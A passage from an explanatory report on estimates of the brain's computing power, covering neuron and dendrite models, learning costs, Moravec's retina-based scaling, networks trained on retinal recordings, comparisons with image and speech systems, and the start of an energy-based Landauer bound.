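The count also includes many multiplications by zero. If each synapse receives one spike per second, only about 45 of the 44,730 entries in the first layer's window are spikes. A program that skipped the zeros would need about 6,000 additions there instead of 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps. The other six layers would still need 7×10^9 FLOP/s per cell, so the total would fall by less than a factor of three. The network that was sufficient to imitate the cell without NMDA receptors lacks those six layers. With the same window, skipping zeros would reduce its computation to about 6 million FLOP/s per cell, so by this count, imitating the cell with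 NMDA receptors takes about a thousand times as much computation.

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound on the cell's complexity because a much smaller network might do as well. Their training process may have failed to find one, and they searched only two families of network. They released their data so that others could look for smaller networks, and published a journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, in 2021. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Hebrew University brain-research centre where all three worked, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons", but leaves open how much of this complexity the brain uses.

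Counting the units underestimates how much computation the network does. It has 896 units, in seven layers of 128 channels, and each unit after the first layer combines 4,480 numbers every millisecond. Together, the units take about 1.5 million times as many operations as one of Izhikevich's model neurons.

The bound applies only to imitating the Hay model under random input. A faithful copy of the real cell could take more computation if the cell does things that the model omits. If the brain depends mainly on firing rates, a copy could take less, because it could ignore much of the millisecond timing that the network had to reproduce.

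A system can be hard to predict without being able to do a hard task. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching one pyramidal cell to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cell could do this.

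### Why branching may limit the cost

Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith why dendrites may add little computation. In many models, each dendritic branch sums its inputs and applies a non-linearity (an operation, such as a threshold, whose output is not proportional to its input). The branches then join on the way to the cell body. Since each input enters this branching tree at one place, there cannot be more non-linear operations than inputs.

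Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linearity. A neuron without dendrites costs:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

If ten branches each handle 100 inputs and pass their results to the cell body, the cost is:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The branches let the neuron compute more interesting things, but they add only 11 per cent to the amount of computation required. Even with a separate branch for every input, that amount would rise only about elevenfold.

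Poirazi and colleagues (2003) imitated a detailed model of a pyramidal cell with a two-layer network, which explained 94 per cent of the variation in the cell model's responses, compared with 82 per cent for a single-layer network. Several experts told Carlsmith that a few dendritic subunits per neuron would probably be enough.

The argument is weaker if a program computes a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives there. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A neuron without dendrites then needs one addition and one non-linearity, or 11 FLOPs, per millisecond. A neuron with 100 branches that each recalculate their non-linearity every millisecond needs about 1,111 FLOPs, or a hundred times as many, and one with a thousand branches would need a thousand times as many.

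A program might avoid this by recalculating less often. Christiano suggested collecting the inputs over several milliseconds and then calculating all the spikes the neuron would have sent in that time. Sarpeshkar's estimate seems to assume that a firing decision requires computation only when the neuron fires. Neither shortcut would work for a dendrite whose state changes quickly between spikes in ways that affect later spikes. Spikes that travel back along the dendrites also complicate the simulation, because they carry information from the cell body to the branches.

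The tree argument also suggests how a network might be made smaller than the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained. In their network, every channel in a layer receives input from every channel in the layer before, but a dendrite's branches are not connected that way. The network also reprocesses a window of past activity each millisecond, whereas a set of equations can store a branch's current state in a few numbers and update them. A model that used both features of the real cell might need far fewer operations, but the argument does not show how many.

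Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks probably don't require a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. He allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synapses, and treats Izhikevich's model, at about 10^15, as a reasonable default. He gives the seven-layer network some weight, but is reluctant to base a much higher estimate on a single study. He notes that his interviewees may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

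### The cost of learning

The discussion so far has treated synaptic weights as fixed. But a brain changes them as it learns, so a program that copies it must calculate those changes. Classic models in neuroscience use Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it. Carlsmith roughly estimates that these rules take three to five FLOPs per update.

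Another comparison is with machine learning, where most artificial networks learn by first-order gradient descent. This method works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The calculation runs backwards through the network and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured estimates near this. Researchers disagree about whether the brain uses anything like gradient descent.

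Other learning methods would need more or less computation. Second-order methods also take account of how the slope of the error changes, and the computation they need grows much faster with the size of the network. Christiano considered it extremely implausible that the brain uses them. A method that needs less computation makes random changes and keeps those that lead to reward, but Richards thought that people learn from less data than it would need.

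Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed a more complex model of the synapse, in which several interacting variables change at different speeds so that new memories do not quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith guesses that this would multiply the computation a simple model needs by 2 to 30. But when Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 such variables per synapse to a learning program, its running time rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.

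The brain's energy use also gives a rough indication of how much computation learning adds. Lennie estimated that maintaining the voltage of neurons, sending spikes and restoring the cells afterwards use 54 per cent of the cortex's energy. If computation were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the total, because learning shares the remaining 46 per cent with everything else. But a process that uses little energy can still take many operations to simulate.

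Connections between neurons form and disappear too slowly to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. If human synapses changed at that rate, the brain would replace roughly 2 to 40 million of them per second, compared with at least 10^13 synaptic events per second. Even if each replacement took a million FLOPs, the total would be at most about 4×10^13 FLOP/s.

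The computation needed to change the strength of existing synapses is harder to bound, because some changes happen within milliseconds. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, learning would require at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Kording also suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels too, which far outnumber its synapses. The effect of a "factor of two" for learning depends on what it multiplies. It hardly matters for a model that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would add another 2×10^21 FLOP/s to a brain of seven-layer networks if learning had to update all their weights. Beniaguev and colleagues think learning changes only the first layer, which represents the synapses, and that the later layers represent fixed properties of the cell.

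Carlsmith had already allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for the immediate effect of a spike, and his best guess is that this range also covers learning. He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in any estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Slow chemicals and glia

Neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals that act on whole groups of cells, can reconfigure a circuit. Simulating most of them probably takes little computation, because they spread slowly and one calculation can serve many cells. Some are also released rarely. Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimated that a cell releases one packet of the hormone oxytocin every few seconds, and that one nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a packet.

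Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, are about as numerous as neurons. Some glia process information, although biologists long regarded them mainly as support cells. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that in zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are not working, and then trigger a change in behaviour. Astrocytes can respond to neurons within about 120 milliseconds, although many of their signals take seconds.

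If modeling a glial cell took as much computation as modeling a neuron, glia would only double the computation needed for firing decisions. They could add more if a model had to track each astrocyte's contact with every synapse it surrounds. Carlsmith expects neither glia nor neuromodulators to raise the total much, though both clearly matter to how the brain works.

### Levels of detail and the highest estimates

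Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate the brain at successive levels of detail, rather than choosing a single neuron model. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for populations of neurons to 10^43 for single molecules. Between these, a network of spiking neurons takes 10^18, a model of the brain's metabolism takes 10^25, and one that tracks the states of protein complexes takes 10^27. Carlsmith noticed that the method they use elsewhere implies a higher figure for the spiking network, since 10^15 elements at ten FLOPs per element and a thousand steps per second would take 10^19.

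At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, an informal poll suggested that the level of detail needed lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The computing power required at those two levels differs by seven orders of magnitude, and the attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

Several high estimates are near 10^21. Tim Dettmers reached that number in 2015 by allowing for computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. Sandberg considered running a Hodgkin-Huxley model for each synapse as if it were a separate compartment. With his figures of 10^11 neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron, that would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Thagard's estimate from proteins, also 10^21, contains an arithmetic error. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 processors instead of 10^20.

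These estimates do not confirm one another, because they count different things. Each also assumes that a program must track those things separately. Sandberg calls Thagard's claim a strong one and tests such numbers against speech recognition. When he wrote, a graphics processor performing 10^11 operations per second could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain performed 10^22 operations per second, that processor would have only a hundred-billionth of its power. Sandberg finds it hard to believe that a machine with so small a fraction of the brain's power could do the work of even a small part of it.

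### Simulated brains and a real worm

People who build brain simulations have estimated how much computing power simulating the brain would take. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Markram estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and, in 2018, about 4×10^29 for one that included the brain's molecules. Izhikevich estimated that a real-time simulation would need about a million 384-gigahertz processors, or about 4×10^17 processor cycles per second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) estimates the brain's computing power at up to 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s, based on a speculative theory in which neurons form spherical groups.

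The builders' figures show how much computation their chosen models need, but not whether those models contain enough detail to behave like a brain, or whether simpler ones would fail. The length of the time step alone can greatly change the amount of computation. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that some standard methods need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise. A simulation with steps that short needs a thousand times as many of them as one with millisecond steps. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses millisecond steps, and his networks of simple spiking neurons can still recognise numbers and predict sequences of them.

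Simulating the worm *C. elegans* takes little computing power, even with elaborate neuron models. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per cell, Hodgkin-Huxley models of its 302 neurons would take about 4×10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of the 10^14 that a V100 can perform. Using a seven-layer network for every neuron would take about 6×10^12 FLOP/s, or 6 per cent of one V100. Even the Hay model, at roughly 10^13 FLOP/s per cell, would need only about 30 V100s.

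Yet Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system. A map of the worm's connections does not by itself show how strong each one is or how each cell responds to its inputs. Larson's experience with the project also made him doubt that very simple neuron models would be enough. If he is right, each neuron would take more computation to simulate, but the worm has only 302, and a single modern processor could still run most of the models in use with capacity to spare.

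## Scaling up from the retina and other sensory circuits

A functional estimate doesn't require deciding how much detail a model neuron needs. The estimator picks a part of the brain with a known job, finds a program that does the same job, and counts the program's operations. The estimator then multiplies that count by the ratio of the whole brain's size to the part's size. This works only if the program matches what the part does and the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as that part.

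Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind. He had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s, so he compared vision programs with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

### Moravec's calculation

The retina's light-sensitive cells, called photoreceptors, pass their signals through layers of other neurons to the ganglion cells. The axons of about a million ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries the results deeper into the brain. Moravec treated each axon as reporting an edge or some motion in one patch of the image. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect either, and he judged that the retina processes about ten images per second:

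10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS. The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he put at 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

Reasonable changes to the inputs in the first line would make the total a few times larger. People stop seeing separate frames at roughly ten images per second, but as Moravec acknowledged, they can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Processing images at that rate would take five times as many instructions. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, allowed "a few hundred" instructions per detection instead of 100, and called the step from retina to brain risky. Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

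The total comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, and Izhikevich's simple model does need about 13 times as much. But Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

### How much bigger the brain is than the retina

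Moravec's own measurements do not quite give a factor of 100,000. In 1998, he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, making the brain 30,000 times as large. In 2000, he gave a width of two centimetres and a thickness of a tenth of a millimetre. If the patch is round, its volume is about 0.03 cubic centimetres and the factor is about 48,000. If it is square, the volume is 0.04 cubic centimetres and the factor is about 37,000. These figures would reduce his total only to between 30 and 50 million MIPS.

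Other measurements make more difference. Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose synapse estimate appeared earlier, took the retina to have an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. That makes 0.4 cubic centimetres, and the brain is then less than 4,000 times as large. Carlsmith also compared the two by neurons, synapses and energy use:

| Basis of comparison | Brain divided by retina | Total from Moravec's 10^9 per second |
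|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would have multiplied his retina estimate by 1,000, giving 10^12 instructions per second for the brain, a hundredth of the figure he published. (The table's factor of 10^4 excludes photoreceptors, which make up most of the retina's neurons.) His published figures imply 10 instructions per second for a retinal neuron and 1,000 for an average neuron in the brain.

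He defended this on the grounds that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. If evolution can produce either two small neurons or one big one with the same energy and material, then volume should be a better guide to computation than the number of cells. Sandberg replied that the volumes are not comparable because the two tissues differ in structure and constraints, and he preferred to count neurons. Using volume also has the disadvantage of including white matter, which takes up a lot of space but may need very little computation to copy.

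The hundredfold difference is easier to defend by counting synapses. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, or ten per neuron, while the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. If computation is proportional to the number of synapses, an average brain neuron does 100 to 1,000 times as much as a retinal one, and Moravec's factor is at the low end of that range. But Carlsmith did not know where Sarpeshkar's figure came from. And a retina estimate scaled up by synapses is not independent of the anatomical estimates, because it uses the same uncertain count of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in the brain.

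Moravec may also have reached the factor of 100 by treating the retina and cortex differently. In *ripples and puddles*, he wrote that dozens of retinal neurons together detect whether there is an edge at each point of the image, and that a program needs over 100 calculations to do the same. If each neuron in the cortex instead does a task of that size by itself ten times a second, it does the equivalent of 1,000 calculations per second, the figure that his 1998 total implies. He assumed that neurons elsewhere in the brain do about as much computation as those in the visual system, but said that most of the brain remains mysterious.

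Moravec raised his estimate twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got about 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14.

The higher figure is sometimes dated to 1988. *Building a brain, revisited* (Nagle, 1990) cites the book for 10^14, but in bits per second. At the paper's 64 bits per floating-point operation, that would be about 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith attributes the sentence that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina to the 1988 book, but the same sentence appears word for word in the 1998 paper. Moravec's own recollection of 10^13 is therefore the better guide to his 1988 estimate. Reaching that figure still requires scaling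 up from the retina by a factor of 10,000, ten times what his later neuron counts would give. He had already remarked in 1988 that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so he may have chosen a compromise between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume.

### Chess and memory as checks

Moravec found support for his retina-based estimate in Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal at chess, Moravec reasoned that Kasparov was using his brain's computing power with an efficiency of 1/30, a figure Moravec considered plausible.

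But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate of the brain's power that he wanted to check. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) adds that hardly anyone but Kasparov could be so efficient, which is also a guess. If the brain's true figure were 10^15 instructions per second, the efficiency would be about 1/300, and at 10^17 it would be about 1/30,000. Neither efficiency would be absurd, because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

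The check looks stronger against low estimates, but only if Kasparov and Deep Blue used computation equally well, and there is little reason to think they did. At 10^12 instructions per second, a whole brain would have only a third of Deep Blue's power, so with equally efficient computation Kasparov could not have matched it. But chess machines reached his level mainly by exploring far more sequences of moves than he did, and a better program might have played as well with much less computing power.

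Moravec also compared memory with speed. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so they can run through their whole memory in about a second. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But he explained that computers have this ratio because buyers like machines that respond on a human timescale. Video processors have many more MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse cameras have far fewer. A brain could easily have a different ratio too, so the match is only weak evidence of its speed.

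### What the retina computes

Biologists have found many retinal computations besides detecting edges and motion. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) lists about 40 types of ganglion cell. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) cites at least 32 in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque. One expert told Carlsmith that humans have about 20.

Some of these cells respond to movement in only one direction. Some fire when an object moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does when the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Some fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for the delay in the photoreceptors. The retina can also signal that an expected flash in a regular sequence has failed to appear, and it adapts to light levels that vary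 by about nine orders of magnitude over a day.

Moravec allowed one detection for each axon in the optic nerve, and each axon comes from a single cell of a single type, so the existence of forty cell types does not make his estimate forty times too low. The estimate would be much too low if these other computations needed many more than 100 instructions each.

Meister thinks that one fairly simple model explains most of them. Between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells are bipolar cells, and each of these adds up the recent light around it, with positive weights for some points and moments and negative weights for others. The result, B, passes through a non-linear step, N, which typically blocks negative values. A ganglion cell then multiplies the outputs of many bipolar cells by weights, w, and adds them:

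G = sum of w × N(B)

For some cell types, the model must also include inhibition from amacrine cells, which connect neurons sideways. If light moves from one part of a ganglion cell's field of view to another while the total stays the same, some bipolar signals rise and others fall, so a plain sum would cancel out. Blocking the negative values lets only the rises through, and the ganglion cell fires. Different weights and non-linear steps produce the other computations.

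The cells in this model are mostly simple summing units without separate dendrites. Exceptions include starburst amacrine cells, which help detect the direction of motion and whose branches seem to compute separately. A modeller can treat each branch as one more unit. Meister concludes that even if single neurons can do elaborate computation, the brain may not always use that ability.

A model like this needs more computation than Moravec allowed, though not enormously more. Sarpeshkar estimated at least 10^10 FLOP/s for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure, by counting one multiplication for each of a billion synapses 12 times a second. The number of inputs also suggests that Moravec's figure is low. Adding up the signals of 100 million photoreceptors once for each of ten images per second takes 10^9 additions per second, which equals his entire estimate. In bright light, the load would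 be smaller, because most of the useful signals then come from about five million cones.

### Networks trained on real retinas

Researchers can also estimate the retina's complexity by experiment. They remove an animal's retina, show it images, record the spikes of its ganglion cells with an array of electrodes, and train an artificial network to predict the spikes. The computation needed to run the network gives an estimate for the retina.

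Simple models apply one filter to the image and pass the result through a threshold. Virgili and Marre report that these work for some artificial stimuli and some cell types but fail to generalise to natural scenes. Two-layer networks can predict responses to briefly flashed photographs, but moving natural scenes seem to require at least three layers.

Carlsmith worked out the cost of two networks trained on naturalistic images. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a two-layer recurrent network, in which each layer also receives its own output from the previous time step. It captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variance in the spiking of primate ganglion cells, meaning the part of the variation that depends on the image and not on chance. The first layer has 50 units, which read a patch of 31 × 31 pixels and 50 earlier outputs:

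(31 × 31 + 50) × 50 ≈ 50,600 multiply-and-add steps

The second layer also has 50 units:

(50 + 50) × 50 = 5,000 multiply-and-add steps

The network takes about 110,000 FLOPs per run and runs every 0.83 milliseconds, so it needs a little over 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assigned all of this computation to each ganglion cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for a million cells. But Batty and colleagues designed the network to share its layers among cells, so the actual computation per cell could be much lower.

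Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the responses of salamander retinas. The correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses was above 0.7, while the retina's own reliability across repeated showings of the same stimulus was 0.8. According to Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers, the network needs about 2×10^10 FLOPs to predict one second of a single cell's output.

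Predicting the responses of more cells enlarges only the network's last layer, which takes little compute. For 2,500 cells responding to the same 50 × 50 pixel patch, the total rises only to 2.24×10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Typical experiments include only 5 to 15 cells, and with ten cells the network needs about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell. A million ganglion cells would therefore need about 10^13 or 2×10^15 FLOP/s, depending on how many cells share a patch. Carlsmith used 10^13 but was not sure how to choose between them.

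Even this is 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling the two networks up to the whole brain with Carlsmith's factors gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, mostly above his anatomical range of 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith considers these results only weak evidence for higher totals.

One reason is that the networks' size reflects their designers' choices. Nobody has shown that a retina needs a network this large. In a 2016 talk, Meister reported that a model with a single filter and a non-linear step had a correlation of 80 per cent with the retina's response to a naturalistic movie, while responses to repeated showings agreed at about 85 to 90 per cent. In Batty's network, 50 units each apply a filter to the patch, so a model with one filter should need far fewer operations. However, the recordings came from different animals and stimuli, so we can't conclude from these scores that the simpler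 model is as good.

EfficientNet-B2, an ordinary image-recognition network, takes about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten colour images per second, each about 20 times the size of the patch used by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. It has to find edges and much else to recognise an object, yet it needs half as many operations as the salamander network. Predicting when a particular cell will spike may be harder than extracting the information that the spikes carry.

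A network can also predict the retina's spikes but work quite differently from it. In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues found that a deep network reproduced the retina's response to an omitted flash. They suggested, based on the network's internal workings, that the response arises where different types of bipolar cell converge. Ebert and colleagues (2024) showed instead that it depends on an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. The size of a successful network is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the retina performs.

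The networks could also be too small. The researchers trained them on small, black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, and the models did not adapt to changing light. Baccus noted that a good average score doesn't measure how much the errors matter, since a model might score well but miss a tiger in the bushes. Predicting each cell separately may also lose information in how cells fire together.

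Later work has not settled how large a network has to be. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) tests a new kind of network, but on the same group's recordings of 26 salamander ganglion cells from three experiments. Virgili and Marre warn that networks may generalise poorly even when trained with safeguards against overfitting (learning the accidents of their training data). They think maps of the retina's connections could help constrain the models. Models constrained this way might give a better idea of the computation the retina needs.

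### Whether the retina is typical

Even a perfect figure for the retina would leave open how to apply it to the cortex. In *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, jrohwer wondered whether Moravec's paper would convince Professor Paul Grobstein. Grobstein answered that it did not, because Moravec had taken the instructions needed for one of the retina's many tasks and assumed that they were typical of any volume of the nervous system.

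Grobstein offered a much higher estimate "for fun" by assuming 10^12 neurons, each processing a million instructions per second. That makes 10^12 MIPS, although he wrote 10^18. Both inputs are far above the usual figures, so his estimate is not a serious alternative to Moravec's, but his objection does not depend on it.

The retina differs from the cortex in ways that could matter. Its signals flow almost entirely in one direction, whereas the cortex has more connections and more loops that feed a cell's output back into the circuit. The retina changes less with experience, so a program that copies it may need much less learning. It must also fit inside the eye and let light through to the photoreceptors. Most of its neurons release neurotransmitter in graded amounts instead of spiking. It also lacks the cortex's large pyramidal cells, whose dendrites greatly raise some estimates.

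None of these differences proves that a given amount of cortex does more computation. Moravec argued that the retina may do more computation than average for its size, because vision is so important that there has been strong evolutionary pressure to perfect it. Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple, since it has around a hundred cell types and probably uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

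Scientists may understand the retina better than the cortex because it is easier to experiment on, rather than because it is simpler. They can keep a retina working in a dish and control its entire input by shining patterns of light on it. They cannot control all the input to a piece of cortex this way, because it comes from many other regions. Simple models have had less success in the cortex, but this difference in experimental access makes that weaker evidence that the cortex is more complicated. The same models might still fail if the cortex were easier to study. Learning seems to be the most serious gap in scaling up from the retina, because the retina offers little evidence about how much computation learning adds.

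### Hearing, speech and the cerebellum

Other writers have applied the method to various tasks and parts of the brain. Merkle used the retina, as Moravec did. Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, used a model of hearing by the engineer Lloyd Watts and a simulation of part of the cerebellum. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, compared brain functions with several AI systems, including one that transcribes speech.

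| Estimate | Job | Operations per second for the job | Scaling factor | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Comparing the centre of each patch with its surroundings | 10^10 | 100 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, from Watts | Locating sounds | 10^11 | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, from the cerebellum | Work of 10,000 neurons | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^15 |
| Drexler, 2019 | Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 1,000 | 10^12 |

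Merkle allowed 100 additions for each of a million ganglion cells, where Moravec allowed 100 instructions, but repeated them 100 times a second instead of ten. He then scaled up by the number of neurons in the brain, for which he used a very wide range. His estimate overlaps with Moravec's but does little to confirm it, because both rest on nearly the same account of the retina. Merkle counts a program as equivalent to the retina if it computes local contrast about as often as the ganglion cells do, even if it leaves out the other computations that Meister describes.

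Watts took equal performance to mean locating sounds as well as a person can, and estimated that this would take 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil assigned the task to regions with at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. Researchers can measure this skill in both people and machines, an advantage over comparing spikes. But those regions may also help to recognise voices or pick out one speaker in a crowd. If locating sounds takes up only a tenth of their activity, the total for the brain rises to 10^15 calculations per second.

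The cerebellum simulation is close to the neuron models of the previous section, and its 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron is about the same as Izhikevich's model. Equal performance here means that the simulated patch behaves like real tissue, without any test of a skill such as catching a ball. Kurzweil scaled up by the number of neurons in the brain, but scaling up by mass would give a higher estimate, because the cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons and only a tenth of its mass. At 10,000 calculations per second each, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would need about 7×10^14 calculations per second, and scaling that up by mass would give nearly 7×10^15 for the whole brain. The figure of 10,000 could also easily be too low for the cortex, where neurons have far more synapses.

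Drexler tried to avoid the difficulty of assigning a task to a piece of tissue. He used a rough measure called immediate neural activity, which is the brain activity that could contribute to the task. For speech, he compared an assumed thousandth of the brain's activity with a system that needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe one speaker in real time. He concluded from several such comparisons that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. The share of activity is a guess, and any error in it changes the estimated total by the same factor. The speech comparison also measures performance only by the accuracy of the transcript. A listener also follows the meaning and notices the speaker's mood, so some of the activity that Drexler assigned to transcription may serve those purposes instead.

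### Image networks and the visual cortex

The method's most ambitious application is to the visual cortex, because it belongs to the part of the brain that forecasters most want to match. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, the network's five best guesses include the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. At least one person has done about as well, scoring 94.9 per cent. The network uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

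He very roughly estimated that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If classifying images were all it did, and the network did it as well as people do, scaling up by neurons would give only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the brain. Two corrections would raise this. The visual cortex may devote only a fraction of its capacity to classifying images, and the network may need to be larger to match people:

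total = 10^10 × increase needed to match people ÷ (visual cortex's share of the brain × fraction of its capacity used for the task)

Suppose the visual cortex is 1 per cent of the brain and uses 10 per cent of its capacity for this task, and that this share of its capacity is equivalent to a network needing ten times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2. The estimate for the whole brain is then 10^14 FLOP/s. If the visual cortex uses only 1 per cent of its capacity for the task and the equivalent network needs 100 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, the estimate is 10^16 FLOP/s. No experiment has yet measured the share of capacity used or the compute the equivalent network would need.

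There is some evidence that the network and the cortex work in similar ways. Units in the early layers of image networks respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Cadena and colleagues (2019) predicted the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys using a network trained to classify images. The network accounted for 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance, slightly more than a network trained directly on the neurons' responses. Yamins and colleagues (2014) got a similar result, around 50 per cent, for an area involved in a late stage of recognising objects.

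The rest of the evidence suggests that V1 does much else as well. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, but the image could explain more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. A mouse's movements predict activity in its V1, as does its estimate of its position in a virtual maze. Human V1 also fills in missing stages of an apparent movement. Several experts told Carlsmith that the traditional view that each area of the cortex has its own fixed task is wrong. If they are right, there may be no definite fraction of V1's capacity to put into the formula.

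The test score may also exaggerate how well the network sees. Barbu and colleagues (2019) found that image-recognition systems performed 40 to 45 per cent worse on photographs chosen to remove biases in the usual tests, although a newer system soon made up part of the loss. People can probably recognise many more than 1,000 kinds of object, including particular mugs and chairs. But when Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed images for a fifth of a second, networks were over five percentage points more accurate than people on ordinary pictures, though people generally did better on distorted ones.

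Carlsmith takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that his anatomical range is not much too low. Even if the visual cortex is only 1 per cent of the brain, the two corrections would have to multiply to more than 100,000 for the estimate to exceed the range's upper end of 10^17 FLOP/s. For example, the cortex might use only a thousandth of its capacity to classify images, yet do it as well as a network that needs more than 100 times as much compute. That is possible, because seeing also includes judging distances, predicting movement and guiding the hands, which the ImageNet score doesn't measure.

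## Limits from the brain's energy and wiring

Every estimate so far depends on a judgement about what some part of the brain does. The brain's energy supply may set an upper limit on its computing power that does not depend on such a judgement. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a device's power supply limits how much information it can erase each second. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). Most estimates of its power use lie between 10 and 20 watts.

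### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what it held. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together to fall, so the surroundings must end up with at least twice as many as before. They do this by absorbing heat, and the least heat that is enough is:

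energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

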